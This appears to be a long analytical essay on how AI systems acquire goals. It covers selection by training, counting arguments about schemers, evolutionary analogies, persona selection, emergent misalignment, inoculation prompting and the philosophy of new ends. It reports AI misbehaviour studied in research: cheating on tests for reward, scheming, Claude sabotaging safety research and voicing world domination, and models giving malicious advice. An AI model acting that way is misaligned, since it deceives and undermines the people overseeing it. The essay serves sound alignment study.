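All three kinds lead to the same behaviour in training, so training rewards them equally, but their behaviour could differ greatly afterwards. The kludge would probably carry on much as before, at least on familiar tasks. The agent that wants reward might act as though someone were still scoring it. The paperclip agent's behaviour would depend on whether being useful to its developers still led to paperclips.

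### Flawed rewards and prior leanings

The agent that does what its developers intended comes last in the table, with 12 points. With a baseline of 13, a policy-gradient update would slightly weaken the pattern behind its honest work on every such task and strengthen the patterns behind the other three. The disadvantage comes entirely from the faulty test and the reward model's higher scores for flattery. If developers fix both, the intended motivation does as well as any other. They can also change the instructions, for example by telling the agent during training that it may do whatever makes the tests pass. Following instructions and earning reward then require the same actions, so training is less likely to weaken obedience. Researchers call this inoculation prompting.

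Selection also has to work on the motivations an agent already has. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to Bayesian reasoning, in which evidence revises a starting probability without erasing it. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that pre-training gives the intended motivation 100 times as much influence as the wish for reward, and that each task with a faulty test multiplies the relative influence of the wish for reward by 1.05. The intended motivation still has about 9 times as much influence after 50 such tasks, but after 150 the wish for reward has about 15 times as much. If the agent never happens to try cheating on a test, the multiplier stays at 1 and the ratio doesn't change. Many current models probably finish their training without having tried some of the tricks that would have increased their reward.

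Other leanings come from the network and the training algorithm. A single goal that applies everywhere may take fewer weights to store than dozens of narrow ones, which favours agents that want reward or paperclips. Narrow aims are quicker to act on, and an agent that wants reward directly can act sooner than one that must first work out why reward serves its goal of making paperclips. Nobody knows how strong these leanings are, so the model leaves many possible goals open. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) sets out rival hypotheses about the goals of an imagined AI of 2027, with the cases for and against each. Kokotajlo and two colleagues gave estimates of 50%, 5% and 20% for the probability that reward would feature prominently among its goals.

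### Counting possible goals

Joe Carlsmith set out the most disputed argument about prior leanings in a report on schemers. An agent without a distant goal needs a fairly specific aim to earn a high reward, while a schemer, which treats reward as a means, could have nearly any distant goal. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers, so other things being equal, training should produce a schemer. Carlsmith puts more trust in a looser version of the argument, in which we should take the possibility seriously because there are so many ways to end up with a schemer, though he admits this version is "not especially principled".

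Belrose and Pope reply with a parody. Consider a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that get all the examples right is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

Nearly all the functions that fit the training sums give nonsense on every other sum. Counting them would lead us to expect the network to learn one of these, but real networks trained on this task do generalise to new sums. Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that every possibility should get equal probability when there is no reason to favour any. If the only possibilities listed are that an event happens or that it doesn't, the rule gives any event a probability of one half.

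*Counting arguments in AI safety*, an essay from May 2026, makes the same point with a puzzle about circles. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge, and someone draws a random straight line across the circle. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if one picks the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point on a random radius and draws the line through it at a right angle to that radius, and 1/4 if one picks the line's midpoint at random from the whole disc. "Random" has no definite meaning here until someone specifies how the line is chosen, and the same is true of a random goal.

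Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the parody counts the wrong things. Training chooses settings of a network's weights, and many more settings produce a simple function than a complicated one. Suppose a tiny network has 20 switches. A general rule for addition fixes 8 of them and works however the other 12 are set, so 2¹² = 4,096 settings produce it. A memorised table of answers uses all 20 switches, so only one setting produces each table. Even if 1,000 such tables fit the examples, a random setting that fits them is about four times as likely to produce the rule as a table. Counting settings therefore predicts that networks generalise, which they do.

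Byrnes thinks that counting possible goals in this way still favours unintended ones in an AI that can already plan far ahead, because a specification that leaves the goal open is short and a great many goals could fill it. He accepts that deceiving people takes more computation than being honest, which weighs against unintended goals, though perhaps only slightly.

This reply rescues counting from the parody, but the conclusion now depends entirely on the weights. Applying it requires knowing how many settings of a large network produce each kind of motivation and how training moves among them, and nobody has measured either. *Counting arguments in AI safety* draws a comparison with evolution in its discussion. The vast majority of possible DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse probably produce one without legs, but evolution readily gives clever animals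 legs because legs help. The paper still treats counting as some evidence, though weaker the further the count is from how developers actually train these systems.

Belrose and Pope go too far in the other direction when they put the chance of schemers arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting an argument for scheming leaves scheming about as likely as it was without the argument, and that probability need not be very low. They mention some positive evidence that scheming is unlikely, such as the tendency of networks to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, but they only sketch it.

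Belrose and Pope also question whether there is a definite goal to count. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't determine whether a frog is after flies or small black dots, since snapping at either would have caught the same number of flies. Belrose and Pope think this is no problem for the frog or for evolution, because the frog behaves well wherever it is likely to find itself, and they hold that all goals are ascribed. That is fair for a frog in its pond, but a change of situation could separate the two goals, as with the mouse in the maze, and the concern about AI is mostly about situations that training did not include.

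### How far training resembles evolution

Human evolution would be poor evidence about AI if evolution never selected for fitness in the relevant sense. Kaj Sotala (2023), in *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, argues that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not the target of selection. A moth breeder who likes pale moths might breed from all of the palest, three-quarters of those in between and half of the dark ones. In Sotala's calculation, each copy of the gene variant for paleness then leaves 45 copies in the next generation, and each copy of the dark variant leaves 32.5. The breeder selected for paleness, and these numbers measure the fitness that resulted.

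In nature, the trait that selection favours keeps changing. Pale peppered moths were common in England until soot blackened the cities and dark moths took over. The pale ones returned as the air got cleaner. Selection can even lower a population's average fitness. If some bushes in a thicket evolve trunks, they shade their neighbours and spread, but once every plant has a trunk to maintain, each produces less fruit than the bushes did.

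Sotala concludes that we should compare people's goals with the particular traits that selection favoured, and that the two match fairly well. People want sex, but many also want children and want to look after them. People had always limited their families, sometimes by infanticide, so even before modern contraception sex did not always lead to raising children. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, have had smaller families than farmers, for whom children are useful. People in rich countries may be weighing the same things as their ancestors did and choosing smaller families, as foragers have.

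This is a good correction to the story about contraception, but it weakens the comparison less than Sotala suggests. In South Korea the birth rate has fallen below one child per woman. People can keep every desire that selection gave them even after those desires stop producing descendants, which is the mismatch Hubinger and colleagues had in mind. Sotala also expects AI to be more faithful to its selection criterion than people are to theirs, because developers keep the criterion constant. They do for a picture classifier, but a coding agent's reward favours passing tests on one task and pleasing a judge on another. By Sotala's own reasoning, we should expect the agent to want those various things, which would make it a kludge.

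Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) raise a different objection in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's weights, acts on every weight directly. Evolution is therefore more like designing a learning algorithm than training a network, and the grid-world searches for an optimal reward had the same structure. Barnett and colleagues think that AI training is closer to what happens in a brain within one lifetime, where the results are more predictable. For example, someone who grows up in a culture that universally condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

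They are right about the structure, and their point weakens any estimate of how large the mismatch in AI will be. But learning within a lifetime also produces goals that differ from what drives the learning. Kokotajlo observes that most people care mainly about things like reputation, honesty and their careers, which tended to go along with genetic fitness and the brain's own reinforcement, rather than about fitness or reinforcement themselves. The example of lending also depends on everyone teaching the same lesson, whereas an AI trained on a flawed reward learns something its designers didn't intend.

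*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* proposes dogs as a better comparison than wild animals, because breeders, like AI developers, choose which behaviour to favour and in what surroundings. Dogs turned out fairly well. Compared with wolves, they have lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and seeing a human face produces a strong hormonal response linked with bonding. The essay cautions, however, that a superintelligent dog might prefer to replace people with even better owners. Breeding also differs from AI training in that breeders must wait for useful variations to arise by chance, while gradient descent calculates how to change each weight. And no genome contains the concept of what people want from a companion, whereas a language model can describe it in detail, though that doesn't show that the model cares about it.

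Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely heavily on evolution in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they defend the comparison on the book's website. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, they write that people who train AI play the role of natural selection, not of engineers designing a machine from first principles. They guess that today's systems are acquiring shallow drives a little like a squirrel's, but their main claim is that any way of growing a superintelligence will run into complications, whether or not there is a parallel in biology. If the claim doesn't depend on such a parallel, it needs support from the study of training itself.

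Evolution shows that selection can produce a capable agent whose goals differ from the criterion that selected it. It can't show how often this happens, because selection produces both narrow and general solutions. Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, gives the example of an animal that might recognise only the exact outline of a rattlesnake, or snakes in general. Either ability would protect it where rattlesnakes are the only snakes.

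### What selection by behaviour leaves out

The behavioural selection model can also seem too flexible, because its motivations, like utility functions, can fit any behaviour, and whatever survives training was trivially fit enough to survive. The model yields definite claims only when combined with a particular graph and particular assumptions about prior leanings.

Even a good graph can mispredict which motivations survive, because the order of events in training matters. If an agent tries a trick early on and is penalised a few times, it may never try a subtler version that would have earned reward. Developers also select among finished models. An agent that wants reward might do very well in training and then fail a later test in which the developers offer it reward for misbehaving. Such selection could favour the intended motivation, but it could equally favour any motivation the tests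 don't detect.

In a later clarification, Mallen granted that an AI's own reflection on its goals may be the main cause of its motivations, and that the model omits it. He also wished he had emphasized culture more, which he thinks explains a huge part of what people want. Selection among our ancestors may explain why some people are more curious than others, or care more about status, but the pianist could want to play Schubert only because other people wrote the music down, taught it and admired it.

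AI systems could develop something similar if many copies read from and write to a shared memory. Notes that lead later copies to repeat them would spread, regardless of what the original training favoured. Mallen has since argued that an AI with largely benign motivations at the end of training could develop dangerous ones while in use, and considers this the most plausible way for consistently hostile AI to arise in the near future.

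## The view that language models take their goals from characters in text

Mallen and Shlegeris treat what a language model learns in pre-training as a prior leaning that selection then acts on. Other researchers think pre-training explains most of an AI assistant's goals. In their view, the model learns from text to simulate many characters with their own aims, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

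Marks and colleagues call this the persona selection model and credit the idea to several earlier writers, including Jacob Andreas and the pseudonymous janus, who wrote about it in 2022, and Murray Shanahan and colleagues, who did so in 2023. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) explains that the newer version adds an implication about the base model, which should already contain all the ingredients of a character if post-training only selects and refines that character.

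A base model can play the Assistant without post-training. Developers have done this by giving it fourteen sample conversations in which an assistant behaves helpfully, followed by a new request, and letting it predict the reply. Marks and colleagues think that after post-training, the network still predicts what the Assistant would write. On this view, the goals belong to the Assistant, much as the wish for revenge belongs to Hamlet and not to the printed page.

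On this view, post-training can teach the Assistant new skills, such as the exact syntax for calling other software. Post-training also leaves a range of possible Assistants, which the conversation then narrows, so the same network may produce somewhat different characters for different users.

### Training as evidence about a character

Marks and colleagues compare post-training to weighing evidence. Before post-training, the network's predictions are spread over many possible characters for the Assistant. Each training example then shifts weight toward the characters who would have written the reply it contains. On this view, one predicts an example's effect by asking what sort of person would reply that way.

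Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Assistant might be conscientious, careless or malicious. A user asks for a short program, and the reply contains a security hole that nobody asked for. Bayes's rule multiplies the prior probability of each character by that character's chance of writing such a reply, then divides by the total, which is 0.0104:

| Character | Prior | Chance of an unrequested hole | Prior × chance | After one example |
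| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conscientious | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 | about 9% |
| Careless | 9% | 5% | 0.0045 | about 43% |
| Malicious | 1% | 50% | 0.0050 | about 48% |

Malice has gone from the least likely possibility to the most likely. A malicious character is unlikely to cause harm only through code, so the model should also become more likely to give dangerous medical advice, even without training on medicine.

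Now suppose the user teaches computer security and asks for a program with a security hole in it. Nearly anyone would comply. If the conscientious and careless characters each have a 95% chance of writing it and the malicious one has a 98% chance, the probabilities of the three characters are 90%, 9% and 1%, almost exactly where they started, so the same code is no longer evidence of bad character.

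The outcome depends heavily on the priors. If the malicious character had started at 0.1%, with the conscientious one making up the difference, the malicious character would end at about 8% and the careless one at about 76%. The account would then predict a careless assistant rather than a malicious one. Nobody has measured such priors in a real network, so it is easier to explain a turn towards malice afterwards than to predict it beforehand.

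### Emergent misalignment

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes how Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training it further on a small, specialised set of 6,000 requests for Python code, each with a reply that contained a vulnerability. Afterwards the model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

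Wang and colleagues got the same effect by training models on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on incorrect car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct advice in the same fields had no such effect. Subtle errors produced slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, while obvious errors led to more absurd or satirical answers. This roughly fits the persona account, because someone who gives obviously bad advice may be joking.

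Traits other than malice also spread. Marks and colleagues cite a model that researchers trained to use archaic names for birds. It began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for example by saying that the US had 38 states. This result is harder to explain away than the one with insecure code, because the people who used those bird names mostly lived in the past.

Still, networks do not update on evidence as Bayes's rule requires. In the invented example, each insecure program favours malice over conscientiousness by 500 to 1, so 6,000 of them should leave no doubt. But when Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned four smaller models on subtly harmful advice for *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), only 17% to 35% of the answers to their test questions were misaligned. A malicious character might hide its malice some of the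 time, which could account for part of the gap. Stronger evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who almost eliminated GPT-4o's misalignment with 120 examples of secure code. A secure program favours conscientiousness by only about 2 to 1 in the invented example, so 120 of them could not outweigh 6,000 insecure ones. Recent training evidently has far more influence than Bayes's rule would give it. Marks and colleagues consider it somewhat too strong to equate fine-tuning with conditioning on evidence, and the comparison is more useful for predicting which traits will change than how much they will change.

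### Inoculation prompting

The security teacher's request is an example of inoculation prompting. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) began each training example with a short instruction asking for the unwanted trait, then tested the model without the instruction. In a simple case, they trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish, in capital letters. When the training examples began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English during testing but still often used capitals.

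They did the same with insecure code, using the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model still learned to write insecure code, but its broader misalignment almost disappeared. A similarly worded placebo instruction that mentioned writing code but no errors didn't help. Anthropic has seen something similar with Claude, which also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination after being trained to cheat on coding tasks, but not when it had been explicitly instructed to cheat during training. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns the part of a bully in a school play.

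Tan and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't involve characters. When an instruction calls for a trait, the network already gives replies with that trait a higher probability, so training on them changes the network less. In the simplest case, with two possible replies, an example pushes up the logit of its reply in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network already gives that reply. If requesting a security hole raises p from 0.01 to 0.95, then 1 − p falls from 0.99 to 0.05. This explanation fits the Spanish case more naturally, since speaking Spanish is little evidence of anyone's character.

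The two explanations are compatible. Surprise accounts for how much the network changes, but not for why training on insecure code should make it hostile to people. Something has to connect insecure code with hostility, and characters in text are a good candidate. The technique doesn't remove the trait altogether. Tan and colleagues found that an instruction about how the model writes code could still bring out broad misalignment, and they could not explain why.

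One result from Tan and colleagues fits poorly with the persona account. Fine-tuning on unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, also made the model somewhat misaligned, and the instruction about malice reduced the effect. They suggest that the model "perceives" malign intent in these examples. Perhaps people who write about having such tastes are often trying to provoke. But if the persona account can explain even this result after the fact, it is hard to know what results it would rule out.

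### Traits from other people's stories

*Story Imprinting* (September 2026) suggests that training examples can change the Assistant's behavior without being evidence about the Assistant. Researchers trained models to write short third-person stories about people who help one another. In one set of 6,000 stories, 100 featured a helper who starts giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. After training on this set, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of ordinary conversations in which the user was rude, and in none in which the user stayed polite.

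Preferences also transferred from the characters to the model. In other stories, the helper's body language suggested that they liked or disliked spreadsheets, though they never said so and always gave good advice. The researchers then asked the model Kimi-K2.6 to choose between working on a spreadsheet and giving emotional support. It chose the spreadsheet 66% of the time after stories in which the helper liked spreadsheets, 16% after stories in which the helper disliked them, and 43% after neutral stories.

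A story about a man who hates spreadsheets is not evidence that its author hates them. On the evidence account, such stories should therefore leave the Assistant much as it was, and *Story Imprinting* presents their influence on the Assistant as a complication for the persona selection model. That influence varied with the kind of character. When helpful characters had one verbal quirk and dismissive characters had another, the Assistant picked up the helpful characters' quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' in about 10%. What the network learns about helpful people thus seems to carry over to the Assistant as another helpful person. This supports the idea that goals can come from characters in text, but it makes selection look more like borrowing from many characters than choosing one.

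### Characters inside the network

If the Assistant is one character among many, researchers should find traces of the others in the network. Wang and colleagues looked for these traces with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once. They trained it on some of GPT-4o's pre-training text and obtained 2.1 million features. They then used steering to test the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad advice. Steering means adding a feature's pattern to the network's activity as it runs, or subtracting it.

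Ten features had a strong effect on misalignment. The strongest, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to an ordinary GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. It grew more active when as little as 5% of the training data was bad, before behavioural tests showed any misalignment. Several other features are active on sarcasm, including one that is active on long passages of satirical bad advice. Some reasoning models rewarded for wrong answers referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

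Vetter and colleagues tried to trace such features back to text by searching a million web documents for those that most activated the features. Many were about villains and domination, and many others were sarcastic opinion pieces. The documents came from a public collection because the models' real pre-training text is secret, and a match does not prove that such documents created the feature. Fine-tuning on the documents did not produce coherent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that another model had written from the same material did, in at most about a tenth of answers. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing character to the role of the Assistant, in which case a villain's monologue alone would not be enough to cause misalignment.

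A simpler method produces what researchers call a persona vector. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, it starts from a plain description of a trait, such as flattery. Researchers record the network's average activity during replies that show the trait, m₁, and during replies that show its opposite, m₀, and subtract:

v = m₁ − m₀

They can then replace the network's activity h with h + αv. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it. They can also measure how far h moves in the direction of v during a conversation, as a warning that the trait is getting stronger.

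Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used similar methods to find where the Assistant stands among other characters. They had three models play 275 roles and answer 240 questions in each. They then averaged each network's activity for each role and looked for the dimension along which the roles differed most. Bards, ghosts and other fantastical figures lay towards one end, and reviewers, evaluators and consultants lay towards the other. The models' ordinary Assistant lay close to the consultants' end.

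Much of this structure seems to exist before post-training. Lu and colleagues took the axis from post-trained models and used it to steer base models as they completed sentences such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant produced more completions describing therapists and consultants and fewer describing people with a religious purpose. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that base models encode emotion as clearly as post-trained ones. Both results fit the claim that post-training refines characters the network has already learned.

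Post-training ties the network only loosely to the Assistant character. Lu and colleagues found that conversations about coding kept the models in character, while therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness drew them out of it. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted far enough to encourage suicidal thoughts. Keeping the model's activity within its normal range along the Assistant axis, a direction that tracks how closely the model keeps to the character, prevented this. If a goal belongs to a character, an assistant may lose the goal when it slips out of character, even though its weights stay the same.

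These studies are good evidence that networks represent characters and that the representations affect behaviour, but they are weaker evidence about goals. Calm, sarcasm and flattery are traits rather than goals, and steering a network towards villainy has a clearer effect on how it talks than on what it would try to achieve.

### The coin flip

Marks and colleagues ran a test that bears more directly on preferences. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a conversation in which the user describes two tasks and says a coin flip will decide between them. Heads means calculating the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, one of the tasks Claude most prefers. Tails means writing a program to poison a city's water supply, one of those it least prefers. The text ends just before the user reports the result, so the model has to continue the user's turn, not the Assistant's.

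The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped, it systematically leaned towards the outcome it preferred. Its base model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%, which is correct for a fair coin.

Post-training must therefore have produced the lean, and it affected more than the Assistant's own speech. The Assistant's traits may have leaked into other characters, including the user. The network may have learned to predict stories in which events go the Assistant's way. Or the network itself may have acquired preferences that match the Assistant's. A more mundane possibility is that post-training simply made conversations about harmless tasks seem more normal. The result is evidence against the idea that a post-trained model purely predicts text, but it doesn't show which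 of these explanations is correct.

### How complete the account is

Marks and colleagues think the persona selection model captures an important part of how assistants behave, but they are unsure how much it leaves out. They describe a range of possibilities that differ on where the agency lies. They use "agency" to mean, roughly, having preferences about the future and acting on them.

A language model's goals may all belong to the character it plays, the Assistant. The network would then be like an operating system, and the Assistant like a person in a simulation running on it. Knowing the Assistant's goals would be enough to predict what the system would try to do.

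Some of a model's goals may lie in whatever selects the character. If developers trained a model to keep users talking, the network might learn several versions of the Assistant with different interests, estimate how bored the user is, and switch versions when boredom rises. The system as a whole would pursue engagement, though none of its characters cared about it. A network could also deceive users this way. If it had to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it could answer such questions as a character whose knowledge stops in 2020. That character would be telling the truth, because the network would never select the better-informed one for those questions. Studying every character in the network would not reveal what the system was doing.

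On the most extreme view, the network itself has goals and plays the Assistant only because doing so serves them. People often picture this as a masked shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction. Marks and colleagues doubt the strong version of this view, partly because post-trained models usually show no sign of such goals when they continue text that isn't formatted as a conversation. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given an unformatted request for a poem about cats, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file. But there are exceptions. When given the opening of a recipe for anthrax, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject, even though the text included no Assistant to refuse.

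Game-playing programs are the clearest reason to think that the account could be incomplete. Networks that start from random weights have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone, without learning from human games. Any goals they have cannot come from characters in text, because they have never processed any text. Training with reward can therefore produce goal-directed behaviour from scratch, and it might do so in a language model too.

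Marks and colleagues reply that a language model already has flexible machinery for simulating agents with all sorts of goals, and that post-training mainly calls for behavior that a helpful, knowledgeable person could produce. They argue that adapting this machinery is easier than building competing machinery. They compare this to vertebrate forelimbs, in which evolution has reshaped the same basic set of bones for different purposes. They also cite studies that compared models before and after post-training and found relatively few new features, under 1% of the total in one case.

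The reply makes it likely that post-training reuses the mechanisms for pursuing goals, but it doesn't show that post-training keeps the characters' goals. A bat's wing, a whale's flipper and a human arm share the same basic bones but serve different purposes. Similarly, a network might use what it learned from text about determined people to pursue a high test score, a goal that came from reward and that none of those people had.

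The extent of reuse may also depend on how much post-training there is. The evidence that post-training only draws out existing abilities is mixed. In one study that Marks and colleagues cite, models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, but in another, small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. Marks and colleagues expect that much longer post-training could make assistants less like any character in the original text, although they had not noticed this during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. Meanwhile, newer models learn from the many web pages about earlier AI assistants, which give them an existing character to build on. Experiments that vary the text or the reward can separate their effects more directly.

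### Where the characters' goals came from

Some goals that assistants express almost certainly come from text. Marks and colleagues wrote the opening sentence of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, about not revealing its secret goal, and let the model continue. It wrote that the goal was making paperclips. They find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training had rewarded this. More likely, the network was predicting what an AI with a secret goal would want, based on stories about such AIs.

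*What secret goals does Claude think it has?* repeats the exercise 100 times with each of two models. Paperclips came up in only 13% of completions from Opus 4 and 18% from Opus 4.5. Other goals included world domination, converting users to Catholicism and building a space colony on Pluto. In 58% of its completions, Opus 4.5 retracted the goal, sometimes objecting that the opening words weren't its own. The variety suggests that the models were inventing secrets to fit the sentence rather than revealing a real one. A goal that changes with every attempt doesn't consistently guide a model's choices, so text can supply the content of a goal without giving the model a lasting goal.

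Even if the persona selection model is entirely right, it doesn't explain where goals originally come from. An assistant that wants to help people would get that goal from the helpful people in its training text, and their goals need explaining too. The other views apply to those people, who had bodily needs, learned from praise and descended from ancestors who survived. A language model would inherit the resulting goals without having gone through any of this itself.

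The network also inherits a distorted version of human goals, because it learns from what people wrote, which doesn't always reflect what they wanted. For example, few people write about their wish to keep breathing, while many write about murderers. Fiction and philosophy also contain goals that no person has ever had, such as an imagined AI's goal of turning the world into paperclips.

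## The view that reasoning can produce new ultimate goals

Some of the people whose writing trains language models would say they reasoned their way to their goals. For example, a man might read about factory farming, think about it for a month, and come to care about the welfare of hens, which he had never considered. Many philosophers doubt that reasoning alone can produce a new ultimate goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* discusses Candace Vogler's observation that the default view among philosophers today is instrumentalism, the view that every reason for action is a reason to take some means to an end. An instrumentalist agrees with Hume that we use reason to pursue goals that come from elsewhere, and would say the man already cared about suffering and had only learned where it occurs.

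People who say that reasoning changed their goals may mean different things. Suppose a student arrives at university with no interest in classical music and four years later loves string quartets for their own sake. She may have discovered something she already wanted. Perhaps intricate patterns had always delighted her, and asking herself why she enjoyed chess led her to try quartets. In that case, her ultimate goals stayed the same and only her beliefs about them changed.

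Reasoning may instead have made her goals consistent. If she preferred concerts to films, films to parties and parties to concerts, she could notice the cycle and give up one of the three preferences. Or she may have acquired a new goal. In that case, she once preferred a film to a quartet and now prefers the quartet for its own sake, and nothing she wanted before explains the change. A modern follower of Hume can accept that reasoning reveals goals and makes them consistent, but not that it produces new ultimate goals.

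### Making a vague end definite

Aristotle wrote that we deliberate about what promotes our ends and not about the ends themselves. Aurel Kolnai answered him in a 1962 paper, "Deliberation Is of Ends". In the 1970s David Wiggins argued that Aristotle's phrase "what promotes our ends" covers the parts of an end as well as the means to it. Taking a drug is a means to relieving pain, while hearing a quartet is part of a musical evening. Someone who wants a good life may therefore have to work out what a good life would consist of before she can look for means to it.

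Suppose the student starts with a vague wish to do something worthwhile with her evenings. She can't work out how to fulfil it from facts about causes and effects, because she hasn't decided what would count. She considers climbing, Portuguese and music. Climbing would take her away from her friends at weekends, and she has nobody to speak Portuguese with. Concerts are cheap, and a friend already goes to them. She decides to get to know the string quartets well. She now wants this as part of a worthwhile life, and so for its own sake.

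Philosophers call this specification. Henry Richardson developed the idea in a dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, and later in the book *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). Roughly, a narrower end specifies a broader one if whatever satisfies the narrower end also satisfies the broader one, and the narrower end adds relevant detail about what to do, when or how. In the dissertation, Richardson extends the account to ends that people value solely for their own sake, and asks how someone can specify an end without being arbitrary. Richardson answers in the book that a good specification makes a person's ends fit together and support one another.

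A Humean will point out that the student began with a desire for worthwhile evenings. Bernard Williams, who defended a view close to Hume's, counted deciding what would make for an entertaining evening as ordinary deliberation from desires one already has. Humeans can accept everything the student did, but they dispute where the added content came from. If climbing and quartets had suited her other ends equally well, then on their account either some further desire decided between them or she simply picked one. Richardson's view works only if coherence among ends is a standard that reason supplies.

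Humeans can reply that wanting a coherent life is just one more desire, but instrumentalists already rely on one standard of reasoning that isn't a desire, which is to take the means to one's ends. A woman who wants to catch the nine o'clock train sets off at half past eight without needing an extra desire to take those means. If she did need one, she would need another desire before she could act on that one, and so on. Instrumentalists therefore can't reject coherence merely because it isn't a desire either. Still, coherence rarely singles out one specification. Reasoning can give the student a more definite ultimate goal than she had, but much of its direction comes from the vague wish she started with.

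### Learning from experience what matters

Elijah Millgram argued in *Practical Induction* (1997) that people learn what matters in much the way they learn facts. Pleasure and displeasure serve as rough observations, and people generalise from them. For example, the student goes to a concert because a friend has a spare ticket, and a slow movement absorbs her completely. The same thing happens at two more concerts. She concludes that listening closely to quartets is worth doing, and she may still think so on an evening when she is too tired to enjoy anything.

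Millgram mainly argues that agents need to be able to reach new ultimate goals by reasoning. Someone who enters unfamiliar surroundings with a fixed list of goals can learn how to achieve them there, but can't learn that something not on the list is important.

A Humean would say that the student has only learned that quartets please her, and that her liking for pleasure supplies the goal. The dispute is therefore about the step from "this pleased me" to "this is worth doing". A theory based on reward does without that inference, since pleasure could directly strengthen her habit of going to concerts.

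One could test for an inference by taking away its support. Suppose the student realises that she enjoyed all three evenings because of the friend sitting next to her. If she had inferred the worth of quartets from her enjoyment, she should drop the conclusion at once, whereas a habit built only by reward should fade slowly over several dull concerts. People sometimes do change their minds at once in cases like this, so Millgram is probably right that inference plays a part. But the test can't show whether she had inferred that quartets are valuable or only that they would please her. If she had a taste for such music from the beginning, she merely discovered it by reasoning.

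### Acting for a value one cannot yet see

The student's case is harder to explain if she gets nothing out of quartets at first. Agnes Callard uses "aspiration" to mean the work people do to acquire a value they only partly grasp. A review of her book *Aspiration* in *The Philosophers' Magazine* mentions a person who takes music appreciation classes and has to work to stay awake. Wanting only the course credit would give her no reason to keep listening once she had it, and she can't be there out of love for the music because she doesn't love it yet.

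In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), Callard argues that familiar kinds of reason can't account for such efforts. The student acts on a "proleptic" reason, one that anticipates a value she doesn't fully see. She knows her appreciation is defective and feels she ought to improve it.

Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, sets out a dilemma about a student who acquires new values. If the new values are continuous with her old ones, she has only worked out what she valued all along. If they aren't, the change looks like something that happened to her rather than something she did. Callard answers that the student's old values don't have to justify the new ones. The student looks up to the person she is trying to become, and that later person's values make sense of her present effort.

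A Humean can again point to an earlier desire, such as the desire to become someone who loves music, perhaps because the student admires a teacher who does. Callard can answer that the student doesn't yet know what loving music is like, and keeps revising her idea of what she wants. This doesn't defeat the Humean, since people often want things they can't describe, such as to know how a mystery novel ends. But the Humean has conceded a lot, because if a desire of this kind is enough, someone can deliberately work to acquire an ultimate goal she doesn't have, and succeed. The two sides still disagree about whether the student's reason for the effort was her desire or the worth of the music.

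*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a critical review of Callard's book, objects that her aspirants respect their pursuits intellectually but have no desire to engage in them. Most beginners probably do like something about music, even if only one tune, and follow that liking. Millgram's account covers their case without any special kind of reason. Callard's account is most useful for explaining the learner who has to fight off sleep.

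In all three versions of the story, some desire came first, as Humeans insist. But a desire can start a process without determining where it ends. Neither the wish for worthwhile evenings nor admiration for a teacher guarantees that the student will come to love quartets, and she may go on loving them after both have gone. If she compared ends, drew conclusions from experience and corrected how she listened along the way, then reasoning helped cause her new goal. None of these examples shows that reasoning could have produced the goal without a prior desire.

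### Judging a future self

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises a problem for anyone who tries to choose new values rationally. Some experiences teach people something they could not have learned in any other way and also change what they care about. Paul's main real example is having a child. In a fictional example, all your friends who have become vampires say it is wonderful, but they are judging with the tastes of vampires.

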